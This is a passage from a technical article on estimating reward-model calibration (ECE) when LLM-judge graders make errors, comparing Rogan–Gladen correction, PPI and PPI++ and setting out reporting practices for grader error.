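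Correcting with one overall error rate also fails when the grader's error rate depends on confidence. In the previous section's example where most errors occur at low confidence, correcting every group with the overall b of 14% leaves the calibrated model with an ECE of 0.10. The correction is too small at low confidence and too large at high confidence, where it gives an impossible accuracy of 1.05.

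A value above 1 like this is a useful warning, but it doesn't always appear. In the opposite example, with most of the errors at high confidence, the corrected accuracies are 0.91, 0.66 and 0.23. These look plausible, but the ECE is 0.04 when it should be 0. Estimating b separately at each confidence level solves this, but requires human labels at each level.

### Combining many verdicts with a few labels

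Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is another way to use human labels on a random sample of the responses in a confidence group. It takes the grader's average verdict on the unlabeled responses and adds the average difference (human label minus verdict) on the labeled ones. In the group at 0.95, the average verdict is 0.8175 and the average difference is 0.1325, so the estimate is 0.95. PPI doesn't need a or b, and the errors can follow any pattern as long as the labeled sample is random.

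PPI++, a refinement of PPI, starts with the average human label and uses the verdicts to adjust it. The adjustment is small when the verdicts contain little information. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI has lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen formula in large samples. They also showed that the best version of PPI++ is as precise as any method can be when labels and verdicts are binary.

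Their variance formulas allow a comparison for the 500 responses at 0.95. The first four rows are for the case where people label 100 of these responses, chosen at random.

| Method | Standard error of the estimated accuracy |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 2.2 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 4.6 points |
| PPI | 3.9 points |
| PPI++ | 2.0 points |
| Reading all 91 rejections | 1.0 point |

Rogan–Gladen and PPI do worse than ignoring the grader, because in a group where 95% of answers are correct, human labels vary little and the grader's mistakes add a lot of noise. Reading the rejected answers works best because this grader is reliable only when it accepts an answer. With a lenient judge, that method would miss many wrong acceptances.

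Lee and colleagues show that a corrected judge, even one that can grade unlimited responses, is more precise than the same number of human labels used directly only under a certain condition. For a grader with a = 0.01 and b = 0.14, the condition holds only up to a true accuracy of about 83%. With b = 0.05, it holds up to about 95%. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences between chatbots met the condition.

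The choice also depends on where the labels come from. When Lee and colleagues simulated a labeled set whose accuracy differed from the test's, PPI became biased, but Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased because it requires only that a and b be the same in both sets. So Rogan–Gladen is better for reusing labels from an earlier test, if the grader's error rates haven't changed, and PPI++ is better when the labels are a random sample from the current test.

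Measuring grader error and correcting for it sometimes add little. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) combined LLM judges' predictions with workers' ratings of AI responses to occupational tasks. The combined estimates typically varied as much as those from human ratings alone and had wider confidence intervals at every labeling budget.

### Preventing errors and reporting them

Using problems with whole-number answers avoids most comparison errors. The prompt can also specify where to put the answer, whether to simplify it, how many decimal places to give and which unit to use. The grader should look for answers in the format that the model normally uses.

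A second grader can review the answers the first one rejected, and people can settle any disagreements. People should also check some of the answers the graders agree on, in case both made the same mistake.

Researchers can also report results under two graders, one strict and one lenient. If the strict grader accepts only correct answers and the lenient one accepts every correct answer, the true accuracy at each confidence level lies between their figures. A reward model that looks overconfident even under the lenient grader is overconfident. If it looks overconfident only under the strict one, researchers need to read the answers on which the graders disagree.

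Gupta and Joshi's survey includes a reporting protocol for studies that train models with automatic graders. Much of it applies equally to tests of confidence:

- the grader's name, version and extraction settings, and the share of responses for which it gave no valid verdict
- for an LLM judge, the limit on its output and its results on responses designed to fool it
- the false positive and false negative rates, or J with a confidence interval, measured on the outputs of the model in the study
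- whether errors are random or depend on features of the response
- whether anyone has audited the reference answers
- the verdicts and code

Fiedler adds that a study should state whether its figures are raw or corrected, whether different models share the same labeled answers, and which sources of uncertainty the intervals include. For a reward model, publishing each response with its confidence would also help, so that others can recalculate the ECE and AUROC if someone later finds a bug in the grader or an error in the answer key.
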